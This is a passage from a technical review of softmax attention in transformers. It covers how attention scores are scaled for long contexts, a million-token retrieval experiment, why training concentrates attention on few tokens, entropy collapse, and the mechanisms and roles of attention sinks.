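The Qwen models use a related rule. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) describes it as multiplying the scores by ln n / ln n_train when the context length n exceeds the training length n_train. With a training length of 1,000, the token's gap of 10 becomes 16.7 at 100,000 tokens and 20 at a million. Its weight is then above 0.99 at both lengths, compared with 0.18 and 0.02 without the rule. However, the multiplication favours whichever token has the top score, so it also strengthens mistakes.

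If the factor is too large, a head always puts all its weight on one token and can't combine information from several. Theorists have therefore looked for a critical scale, the growth rate at which attention neither flattens out nor collapses onto a single token, but they have reached different answers.

In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) find that the factor multiplying the scores should grow as log n. They study a simplified layer in which the queries, keys and values are all just the token vectors, scaled to the same length. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and the layer multiplies these scores by γ ln n. As in the earlier example of one winner among equals, one score is higher than the rest, here by 1 − ρ before scaling. When γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the weights become even as n grows, and every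 token receives the same average, which pulls all the vectors towards one direction. When γ is above this threshold, each token ends up attending only to itself, and no information moves between tokens. At the threshold, each token gives half its weight to itself and half to the rest. The order of growth stays at log n when the similarities vary within a fixed range. Chen and colleagues present the result as a justification for Qwen's rule and for YaRN, a popular method for extending a model to longer texts, although their own table shows YaRN's factor growing as (log n)².

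When scores are normally distributed, the critical scale is √(ln n), as Giorlandino and Goldt concluded for networks at initialisation. Before scaling, the top score already exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 ln n). The gap after scaling has to be of order ln n, so the multiplier only needs to be of order √(ln n).

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the critical growth rate for β, the factor that multiplies the scores before softmax, is a power of the context length n. In its model, the query is a fixed point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the keys are random points on the same sphere. As the text grows, some keys land closer and closer to the query, so the highest scores get closer together. Softmax gives similar weights to keys whose scores differ by less than about 1/β, and on the sphere those keys lie within a distance of about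 1/√β of the query. The expected number of these keys is proportional to n β^(−(d−1)/2), which stays constant when β grows as n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows more slowly, more and more keys share the weight and no single key keeps a noticeable amount. If it grows faster, the closest key takes all the weight. At the critical rate, a few close keys share most of the weight, in proportions that vary randomly from one text to another.

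A power of n sounds much steeper than a logarithm, but over realistic lengths the order can be the reverse:

| Arrangement of the scores | Critical multiplier | Growth from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, all rivals at the same fixed gap | log n | 2.0 times |
| Independent normal scores | √(log n) | 1.4 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 128 | n^(2/127) | 1.1 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 11 | n^(1/5) | 4.0 times |

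The relevant dimension is that of the region the keys occupy near the query. This dimension may be much smaller than the number of entries in a key. Bruno and colleagues argue that the competing scales come from different arrangements of scores and do not contradict each other.

Hayase and Karakida turn that idea into a formula that applies to any row. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores are within t of the top score, counting the top token. With a multiplier β, each of these tokens has at least e^(−βt) times the largest weight, so together the others outweigh the top token unless β is larger than about ln N(t) / t. This must hold for every t, so the critical scale is the maximum of ln N(t) / t. When all the other scores are Δ below the top score, N(t) rises from 1 to n at t = Δ, and the formula gives the logarithmic law, ln n / Δ. On the sphere, the gap between the top two scores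 is of order n^(−2/(d−1)), and the second token alone is enough to produce the power law.

Hayase and Karakida then tested whether trained models follow log n by letting the multiplier grow as a power of log n and finding the best exponent. In Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, the exponent that gave the best predictions was 2.5 on texts of 16,384 tokens and 2 on texts of 32,768. In a small GPT model that learned a separate multiplier for each position up to 1,024, the best exponents were between 0.35 and 0.46. The exponents computed from N(t) alone were 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the small model. In all eight comparisons, the computed and measured exponents were either both above 1 or both below 1.

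The evidence against a universal log n law is good, but the exponents are less informative than they look. At 16,384 tokens, an exponent of 2.5 instead of 1 means multiplying the scores by 1.20 instead of 1.08. Over a fourfold range of lengths, many other growth laws would fit factors this close to 1. The formula also takes a model's scores as given, so it can't predict the right multiplier until someone has measured them.

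### A retrieval test at a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how context length affects document retrieval. They trained BlockSearch, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The model receives a collection of short documents, each with a random four-digit code, followed by a question, and must output the code of the document that answers the question. Each document attends only to itself, while the question attends to all of them. They trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000, the largest of which contain roughly a million tokens.

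On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, 43.8% from 2,500 and 0.2% from 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a conventional search system from the same base model. This system turns every document and question into a single vector and picks the closest match, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. It has no softmax over the collection, so part of the decline must come from the test itself. For each question, the full collection contains 24 near misses, which another model chose for their similarity to the question. A collection of 500 has room for an average of only one near miss per four questions.

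To diagnose the rest, Gollapudi and colleagues looked at layer 19, where the model selects the first digit of its answer. They split the layer's attention output into a part from the right document and a part from everything else. As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, the size of the right document's part fell from 91% of the total to 1%, while the total shrank by only 36%. The layer still added a large vector to the residual stream, but it came from the wrong documents. Attention sinks explained little of this change. The part from the first token, which all documents share, rose from 21% to 35% of the output's size, while the part from the other documents' content rose from 28% to 87%. These percentages don't add up to 100 because the parts point in different directions. A second model, built on the smaller SmolLM2, showed the same replacement.

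Gollapudi and colleagues call the cause attention dilution, but their measurements show that dispersion in the strict sense accounts for less than half of it. In the six heads of layer 19 that retrieve documents, the right document's share of the attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018. A collection 20 times as large would by itself have cut the odds in that document's favour by a factor of 20, leaving it a share of about 0.2. The further hundredfold drop occurred because its best score fell from 25.3 to 13.9, far more than the combined score of the other documents did.

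The query must have changed, because the right document attends only to itself and so its keys are nearly the same in a collection of any size. The query at layer 19 depends on what earlier layers gathered from the whole collection. Dispersion in those layers may have damaged it, in which case the effect compounds from layer to layer. The larger number of near misses could also have damaged it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

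Gollapudi and colleagues tried three remedies. The first adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no good match can pass on less. The second is Scalable-Softmax, with the number of documents in place of n. The third, called routing, ranks the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and lets the later layers attend only to the best 256. The percentages of right answers on MS MARCO were:

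| Method | 500 documents | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.8 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Constant in the denominator | 96.5 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 95.5 | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| Routing | 96.0 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |
| Scalable-Softmax and routing | 95.5 | 50.0 | 38.2 | 20.5 |
| Conventional search system | 95.5 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for 10,000 documents: 17.8 for Scalable-Softmax and 20.0 for the combination.)

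The constant fails because it reduces every weight in a row by the same factor, so the right document's weight does not increase relative to the others. Scalable-Softmax widens the gaps, but it raised the combined score of the other documents by more than that of the right document, which still received only 0.019 of the weight at 10,000 documents. Routing reduces the number of competing documents to 256, the number used in training, and at layer 16 the right document is among the best 256 for 96% of the questions.

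In these results, accuracy closely follows the right document's share of the attention weight. In the unmodified model, that share is 0.018 at 5,000 documents, and accuracy is 18.8%. With Scalable-Softmax, the share is 0.019 at 10,000 documents, and accuracy is 16.5%. The two models thus perform about equally well when the share is about equal, even though one has twice as many documents to search. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the attention weight, rather than the size of the collection itself, limits the model on this task.

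Scalable-Softmax helped much less on LIMIT, a test with questions about short biographies, such as who likes Joshua trees. The model had no training on this kind of question. With 10,000 biographies, or 1.7 million tokens, Scalable-Softmax alone found a right answer 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the conventional system and 13.5% for Scalable-Softmax combined with routing. The combination scored 50.1% on 46 biographies and 20.2% on 5,000, so even the best of these methods only slows the decline in accuracy as the context grows.

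## Why training pushes softmax attention towards few tokens

BlockSearch failed on 10,000 documents partly because the right document's score was no longer far enough above the others. At ordinary text lengths, a few scores in trained models are usually so far above the rest that they take most of the weight. A new head normally starts with nearly equal weights, so these gaps must come from training. The task may require a head to select a few tokens, or training may favour concentrated weights even when equal ones would work just as well. The difference matters when dropping low-weight tokens, because in the second case they may carry the same information as the high-weight ones.

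### A small lead that grows

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies the second explanation in a model with a single attention row. Its n scores and n value vectors are all free parameters, and its output is the weighted sum o = Σ_j a_j v_j. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, depends only on o. Many combinations of weights and values produce the same o. For example, all the tokens can have equal weights and similar values, or one token can have all the weight. These solutions have the same loss, so if training consistently puts all the weight on one token, the loss can't be the reason.

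Their main result uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−o·β)), where β is a fixed target direction of length one. This is the two-class version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let u_j = v_j·β measure how far the value at token j points in the right direction, and let ū be the average of these numbers under the current attention weights. Then

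du_j/dt = γ a_j

ds_j/dt = γ a_j (u_j − ū)

where γ = 1/(1 + exp(ū)) is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. By the first equation, a value improves in proportion to its token's weight. By the second, a token's score rises if its value is better than average and falls if it is worse.

Suppose two tokens have equal weights, with u at 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. The average u is 0.1, so the first score rises and the second falls, each at a rate of 0.05γ. Both values initially improve at the same rate, 0.5γ. But once the first token's weight reaches 0.6, its value improves at 0.6γ and the second's at 0.4γ. The widening gap between the values pushes the scores further apart.

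Varre and colleagues prove that this loop never reverses. If all the scores start equal and no two tokens start with the same u_j, the tokens keep their initial order, the loss goes to zero, and the weight of the token that started with the best value goes to one, no matter how small its initial lead was.

The effect depends on training the scores and values together. If the weights stay fixed at 1/n, all the u_j grow at the same rate and the loss still goes to zero, so concentration isn't necessary. If the values stay fixed instead, the scores still move towards the best one, but concentration is then the only way to lower the loss. Joint training is the only case in which attention moves away from even weights that would work equally well. The comparison with ū comes from softmax, whose weights must sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Varre and colleagues did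 not see the same polarisation in simulations that replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid for each score.

### How far training gets

The theorem describes training that never stops, and convergence is slow. The ratio of any other weight to the largest is at most

1 / (1 + δG/n)

where δ is the smallest initial gap between two of the u_j, and G is the total of γ over time, which grows like log t. Between a thousand and a million units of time, log t only doubles. With 1,000 tokens and a δ of 0.001, this bound guarantees that the second-largest weight is half the largest only after a time with hundreds of thousands of digits. The bound is very loose, and in the paper's simulations one token takes nearly all the weight far sooner. But the theorem can't tell us how concentrated a model will be when its developers stop training.

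The result for regression shows that how far the weights concentrate depends on how long the error lasts. If squared error replaces logistic loss, the values start at zero and the weights start unequal, the same two equations hold, but γ is now the fraction of the target that the model has yet to fit. This fraction shrinks exponentially, so its total over all time is finite, and the weights stop moving apart, generally before all the weight is on a single token. When Varre and colleagues made the regression problem harder to optimise, the error lasted longer and the weights ended up more concentrated.

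If lasting error drives concentration, values that learn quickly should prevent concentration. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) tests this by changing the learning rate (the step size) of the query and key matrices relative to the value and output matrices. In a one-layer simulation, 5 tokens in each text indicated the answer and 50 did not. When queries and keys learned 100 times as fast as values, nearly all the attention weight went to the 5 relevant tokens. When they learned at a hundredth of the values' speed, the weights stayed close to even. The loss reached zero in both cases.

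They then sped up the learning of queries and keys in small models trained on three datasets in which people had marked the relevant words: SQuAD (questions about a passage), a subject-verb agreement task, and HateXplain (posts labelled for hate speech).

| Task | Query-key speed-up | Test score, before and after | Examples with a large share of attention on relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20 times | 56.1 and 56.9 | 12.7% and 43.0% |
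| Subject-verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 and 93.4 | 41.7% and 76.9% |
| HateXplain | 30 times | 55.7 and 56.9 | 0% and 43.5% |

Task scores barely change, but attention to the marked words rises sharply. The task and the level of performance therefore do not determine how concentrated attention is. This is the best evidence here that training itself affects concentration, because the architecture stays the same and only the step sizes differ.

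In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found that a schedule with larger steps for the values led to focused attention sooner than ordinary training did, on a small task built from a Markov chain. This seems to be the opposite of Vashisht and Ramaswamy's result, but both can hold. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compare how quickly each schedule produces focused attention, while Vashisht and Ramaswamy compare models that perform about equally well.

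### Tasks that require selection

Some tasks cannot be solved with equal attention weights. If a text contains the pairs A 2, B 8, C 4 and the model must then give the number paired with B, the answer is 8, but an equal average of the values would mix all three numbers. Copying the 8 requires putting most of the weight on one token.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyse a simple case in which the target depends only on the last of T random vectors with d entries each. The loss stays on a long plateau before it drops. At the start, the relevant token has a weight of only 1/T, so the model is slow to learn how to use its content. Until it has learned some of this, the scores receive almost no signal about where to attend. Then the same loop as in the one-row model begins, in which better values raise the weight and a higher weight improves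 the values. The plateau grows roughly as T√d, and it shortens in proportion to the number of times the relevant token appears. In a two-layer transformer, the plateau also grew with the length of the text, but as T^0.8.

Here the loop concentrates attention on the right token because the others add only noise, whereas in the model of Varre and colleagues, attention could have concentrated on any token.

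The best attention weights for a task can also be only partly concentrated. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study a task where the answer depends on one token at a random position, with a noisy clue to which one it is. Softmax attention can achieve the lowest possible error on this task, but attention with weights that are linear in the scores cannot. The best softmax weight for each token equals the probability that it is the relevant one, given the clue. The best weights are therefore fairly even when the clue is weak and concentrated on one token when the clue is strong.

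Other tasks require concentration only because of softmax. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studies a task in which a model must average the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. The paper proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves this task, however it was trained, must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token when it outputs zero. ReLU attention solves the task without this concentration because it can give every token a weight of zero.

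That possibility makes the main transformer experiment in Varre and colleagues harder to interpret. They trained two-layer models on short sequences of random tokens that end with a lookup much like the one for B above. They then counted the heads that gave the first token more than 90% of their weight at the random positions, where there is nothing to look up. Among models that solved the task, softmax and other functions with positive weights that sum to one produced more of these heads than linear attention or sigmoid attention without normalisation. This fits the feedback loop, but it also fits Ran-Milo's explanation, because a softmax head with nothing to look up still has to put its weight somewhere. When the loss covered only the final lookup, almost no such heads formed with any function. This doesn't help choose between the explanations, because neither predicts concentration at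 positions where errors aren't penalised.

A second experiment in the same paper separates the explanations better. Every token in a sequence belongs to a group that occurs with only one label, so the model can identify the label from any token, whatever the attention weights. Varre and colleagues took two sequences with different labels and swapped the tokens with the largest weight. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this swap easily reversed the prediction, even though all the other tokens still indicated the original label. The model relied heavily on one token although the task did not require it. The effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

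### Entropy collapse

Concentrated attention can also accompany failed training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the average attention entropy of several kinds of transformer during training. Very low entropy, which they named entropy collapse, tended to accompany a loss that oscillated or diverged. When they doubled the usual learning rate for an image model, its entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

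To test whether low entropy causes instability, the researchers multiplied all the attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than a model trained without the change. Multiplying the scores changes their size as well as the entropy, so the test doesn't show that low entropy alone is harmful.

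The proposed remedy, σReparam, controls how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, which keeps the scores from growing too quickly. Without it, one image model diverged under seven of eight combinations of training settings; with it, the model converged under all eight.

In *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, Hong and Lee (2025) attribute entropy collapse to softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the scores. With 200 tokens and normally distributed scores, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 8 cut the entropy from 4.9 to 0.012, or from about 134 effective tokens to one. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary softmax, the entropy fell, the gradients grew and the loss eventually diverged. Normalising the queries and keys before the dot product prevented this. In their small attention-only model, this normalisation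 also made the final loss much less sensitive to the learning rate, while σReparam hardly helped.

Query-key normalisation is now common in large language models, according to Hong and Lee. *Force without transmission* (2026) studies a kind of collapse other than entropy collapse, in language models of about 10 million parameters. It uses query-key normalisation to rule out entropy collapse and checks that none occurred.

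Collapsed rows are also hard to undo. In the equation for the scores, the score of a token with almost no weight barely changes. The score of the token with the most weight barely changes either, because its value is almost equal to the average. *Echo* (2026) proves that if one token has exactly all the weight, the gradient that reaches the query is zero. Gradients that pass through the values are not suppressed in this way, and Hong and Lee show that the upper limit on a layer's gradient rises as its rows become more concentrated. A network can also start out collapsed. Giorlandino and Goldt find that if the initial query and key matrices are too large, each position attends to a few tokens fixed by chance, and escaping from that state would take prohibitively long.

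Yet low entropy by itself does not ruin training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model works with an average of only 3.4 effective tokens. Restricting attention to a few tokens can even help. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) found that, on eight structured tasks, small transformers that attended only to the highest-scoring tokens could learn much faster than those with full attention and generalised at least as well. The paper attributes this to the narrower range of scores entering the softmax. Entropy collapse therefore seems dangerous when scores grow too large too early.

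### From one row to a language model

Agarwal and colleagues derive a feedback loop like the one-row model's for a complete attention head trained with cross-entropy. In a complete head, however, many positions use the same value vector, and its update is a weighted sum of their corrections. Corrections that point in different directions partly cancel, which weakens the loop.

A real attention head computes its scores with the same learned matrices for every text, rather than learning each score separately. If the seventh token of one text happens to score higher than the others, that lead doesn't carry over to the next text. A lead can grow during training only if it belongs to something that recurs across texts, such as a kind of word or the first position.

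Two other differences from real transformers suggest that the one-row model overstates the effect. First, the model treats each value as a free vector, whereas a transformer multiplies a value matrix by an output matrix. In a synthetic test by Vashisht and Ramaswamy, models with this product often predicted correctly with little attention on the relevant tokens, while models with a single matrix concentrated their attention more. Second, the logistic theorem assumes an answer that the model can predict with ever greater certainty. In ordinary text, several next words are often possible, so the average gradient can reach zero at a finite output. The same happens in regression, where the attention weights stop short of selecting a single token.

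Varre and colleagues found more concentrated attention weights in a 7-billion-parameter softmax model than in a matching sigmoid model. But a sigmoid head with nothing to add can give every token a small weight, whereas a softmax head's weights must sum to one, so the difference could come from training bias, this constraint, or both. Changing the learning rates would separate the two explanations better, but the largest model in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's main comparison has only six layers. Large trained models still have diffuse first layers and dense heads, so other influences can outweigh any general pull towards a single token.

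## Why so much attention goes to the first token

Every text has a first position, so a lead in attention there can keep growing during training. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier, the first token receives 71% of the attention, although it rarely helps to predict the next word. In 2019, Vig and Belinkov called such patterns "null attention", and Clark and colleagues described a similar "no-op" in BERT (both recounted in Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025).

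Xiao, Tian and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to run on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, but performance collapsed once the first tokens dropped out. Also keeping the first four tokens restored performance, but keeping only one or two did not fully restore it. They suspected that the models needed several sinks because their training texts had no consistent first token. Llama 2's developers, for example, put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into chunks, so almost any token could come first in a chunk.

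Two more recent figures for the first token measure different things. Barbero and colleagues report that it receives almost 80% of the attention weight in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 papers, cites a finding that the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. This second figure is a share of heads, and it includes any head that gives the first token more weight than every other token, even if that weight is only 5%.

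Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink head if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. On texts of 64 tokens, the shares of sink heads were:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
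| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The first token's share of attention tends to fall as the text gets longer. The attention sink also appears when the input is random tokens, so it doesn't depend on what the text means.

### What the causal mask does

The causal mask makes the first token the only one that every position can attend to, so it is a dependable place for a head to put its weight. Under the same mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends on just the token and its position. If every text opens with the same marker, that vector is the same in every text.

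Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. The attention output at every later position is an average of several value vectors, which varies less than the individual vectors. The first token's output isn't averaged, so it stands out. To test this, they changed the mask in Llama-2-7B so that a token in the middle of the text could attend only to itself, while later tokens could still attend to it. That token became a new sink. Exaggerating how far its attention output differed from the mean also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so the size of the vector alone doesn't explain the sink.

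Isolation also explains the zeros in the table. When the text is one token repeated, averaging identical vectors returns the same vector, so every position matches the first and attention doesn't concentrate on any one position. GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a different learned vector at each position, which still distinguishes the first token from the rest.

BERT has no causal mask, yet many of its heads attend heavily to separator tokens. Models can therefore develop sinks without a causal mask, though the mask can explain why the sink is at the start of the text.

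Sinks form during training. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after one to two billion tokens. Lower learning rates delayed the sinks, and they disappeared when the researchers cut the training data far enough. When the researchers put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved to that token.

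### From a massive activation to a fixed key

Sun and colleagues trace the sink in Llama and Qwen models to an early feed-forward block, which in Llama-2-7B is the one in the second layer. The block multiplies its input by two matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. For a few entries of the output, this comes to roughly

output ≈ λ (s·h)²

where h is the input after normalisation, s is a direction that these entries share, and λ is very large. An input that lines up with s produces huge values in all of these entries at once, and doubling the alignment quadruples them. Researchers call these values massive activations. They can be thousands of times larger than typical ones.

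The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. It therefore passes through the same linear map in every text, and training has shaped that map so that its output points towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first, but rarely do so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them in later positions, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

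Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the massive activations persist until a block near the end cancels them. Until then, every attention block first rescales its input with RMSNorm, which gives each vector a length of √d, where d is now the number of entries in the full vector. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1 in size. Its length is about 1,416, so RMSNorm multiplies it by 64/1,416. The two large entries become about 45 and the others shrink to about 0.05, which makes the vector almost the same as that of any other token with the same two large entries.

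Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, found that the normalised sink vector in Llama-2-7B is nearly constant across texts. Its entries have a variance of about 0.0001 from one text to another, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. When the researchers replaced the vector with a precomputed average, the model did just as well on downstream tasks.

A nearly constant input to the key matrix gives a nearly constant key. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens differ from one another but all point partly towards that key. Chen and colleagues report that these queries have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the sink key and about −0.2 with ordinary keys. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.) Gu and colleagues found that the sink key is shorter than other keys, so the alignment has to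 make up for its length.

Llama rotates queries and keys by position, which could destroy this alignment over long distances. But Chen and colleagues found that the entries that contribute most to the sink's score are mainly ones that rotate slowly. With the usual settings, a typical pair of these entries takes over 4,000 tokens to make a quarter turn.

The head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink key from the other keys. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with heads of different sizes, the share of sink heads rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% with 128.

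### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 produces a sink in another way, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026). Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned bias b to every query. The score of a token with key k therefore includes the term b·k, which doesn't depend on the current token. If b·k is large for the first token, it raises that token's score at every position.

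The term is large because the first feed-forward block turns the first token's position vector into massive activations in three entries, and the biases and key matrices in later layers respond strongly to those entries. To check each part, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed it and measured the average weight on the first token in 300 texts of 40 tokens, in layers 4 to 11 of 12:

| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
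|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random parts of the same size | 0.563 |

The averages cover the second half of each text, where perfectly even attention would give the first token a weight of 0.034. Changing the first token's position vector removes the attention sink entirely. Removing the biases leaves almost half of the first token's original attention weight, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

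The GPT-2 and Llama circuits both use an early feed-forward block and massive activations, but neither is essential for forming sinks. Sun and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks in a model with attention, and 73.9% of its heads still had sinks. Gu and colleagues found sinks in models with no position encoding. Training produces sinks through such different mechanisms, which suggests that the sinks themselves are useful, but researchers disagree about how.

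### Four accounts of what a sink does

The oldest explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so even when no earlier token is relevant, the head has to place the unneeded weight on some token. Gu and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When they gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, the attention sink moved from the first token to that key, and the model predicted text equally well. Sinks also did not form when the weights no longer had to add up to one.

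In a closely related account, a head that gives nearly all its weight to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream if the sink's value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B, reported by Guo and colleagues (2024), that attends to various tokens in program code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text.

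Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks slow the mixing of information. Each attention block averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to be useful. In their analysis, a change to one token can affect a later one through every chain of positions that connects them, and the strength of each chain depends on the product of the attention weights along it. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so no chain from a later token runs through it, and attention weight placed on it doesn't spread the change. The analysis treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model the change would alter them too.

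They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much more when they removed the start marker. But Gemma had learned to rely on that marker, so removing it could disrupt the model in other ways. The experiment shows that the sink limits mixing in a trained model, but not that training produces sinks because they limit mixing.

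If sinks exist to limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both trends, in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. Other measurements support these trends less clearly. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia had clearly stronger sinks at larger sizes. Sun and colleagues varied the maximum training length and found sinks in 42.1% of heads at 256 tokens, 46.3% at 1,024 and 46.0% at 4,096.

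Sun and colleagues propose instead that sinks help heads concentrate attention on nearby text. They observed that sink heads give most of their other attention to nearby tokens. When they trained models counting only the errors at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. The other accounts don't predict this drop, since doing nothing should be as useful to a head at position 3,000 as at position 30, and the danger of excessive mixing should be greater in a long text.

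Yet a sink can't by itself favour nearby tokens over distant ones, because it shrinks all the other weights by the same factor. Any preference for nearby tokens must come from their scores. Long texts may also offer a substitute for the sink. An even average over thousands of tokens changes little from one position to the next, so later layers could treat it as a constant and ignore it. This wouldn't work at position 5, where there are only a few tokens to average. Nobody seems to have tested whether models trained this way have more heads with even attention.

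### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

Ran-Milo's theorem concerns the trigger task described earlier. Each text opens with a start marker that has no content, and every other token has random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of all tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. It must output zero everywhere else.

Suppose a one-layer softmax model gives a noticeable weight to an ordinary token z at a position where the output should be zero. Because the tokens' contents are independent, other tokens won't reliably cancel z's contribution, so the value matrix must map z to almost zero. But at the trigger, the average has to include z's content, which is impossible if the value matrix has removed it.

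The proof derives the contradiction from two three-token texts. The first consists of the marker, z and the trigger. The second replaces z with z′, which differs from z in one entry. The correct outputs for the two texts differ by half of z − z′. But the model maps both z and z′ to nearly zero, so its outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they include, which can't produce the required difference.

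The marker avoids this problem because no answer depends on its content, so the model can set the marker's value to zero and give it all the spare weight. By the theorem, for any small ε and δ, a model with low enough worst-case error gives the marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The argument works for any attention whose weights add up to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases the weights of the other tokens. ReLU attention violates the first condition. It replaces each negative score with zero and doesn't divide by the sum, so all the weights can be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly and gives the marker no weight at the non-trigger positions. In experiments on texts of 16 tokens, softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not.

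For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. It also assumes a single head in each layer. Two softmax heads in one layer can solve the task without sinks at the non-trigger positions. Both heads average the ordinary tokens, but the second head's values have the opposite sign, so the two outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head moves its weight to the marker, and the first head's average remains. The error can be made arbitrarily small. Ran-Milo trained two-layer models with two heads per layer, and they still formed sinks, so the theorem may describe what training tends to produce even where other solutions exist.

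### Models that manage without sinks

Sun and colleagues conclude that developers can suppress massive activations and sinks separately without making a model worse at predicting text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models under different conditions and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

| Training condition | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
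|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Errors counted at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Errors counted at positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| Errors counted at positions 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

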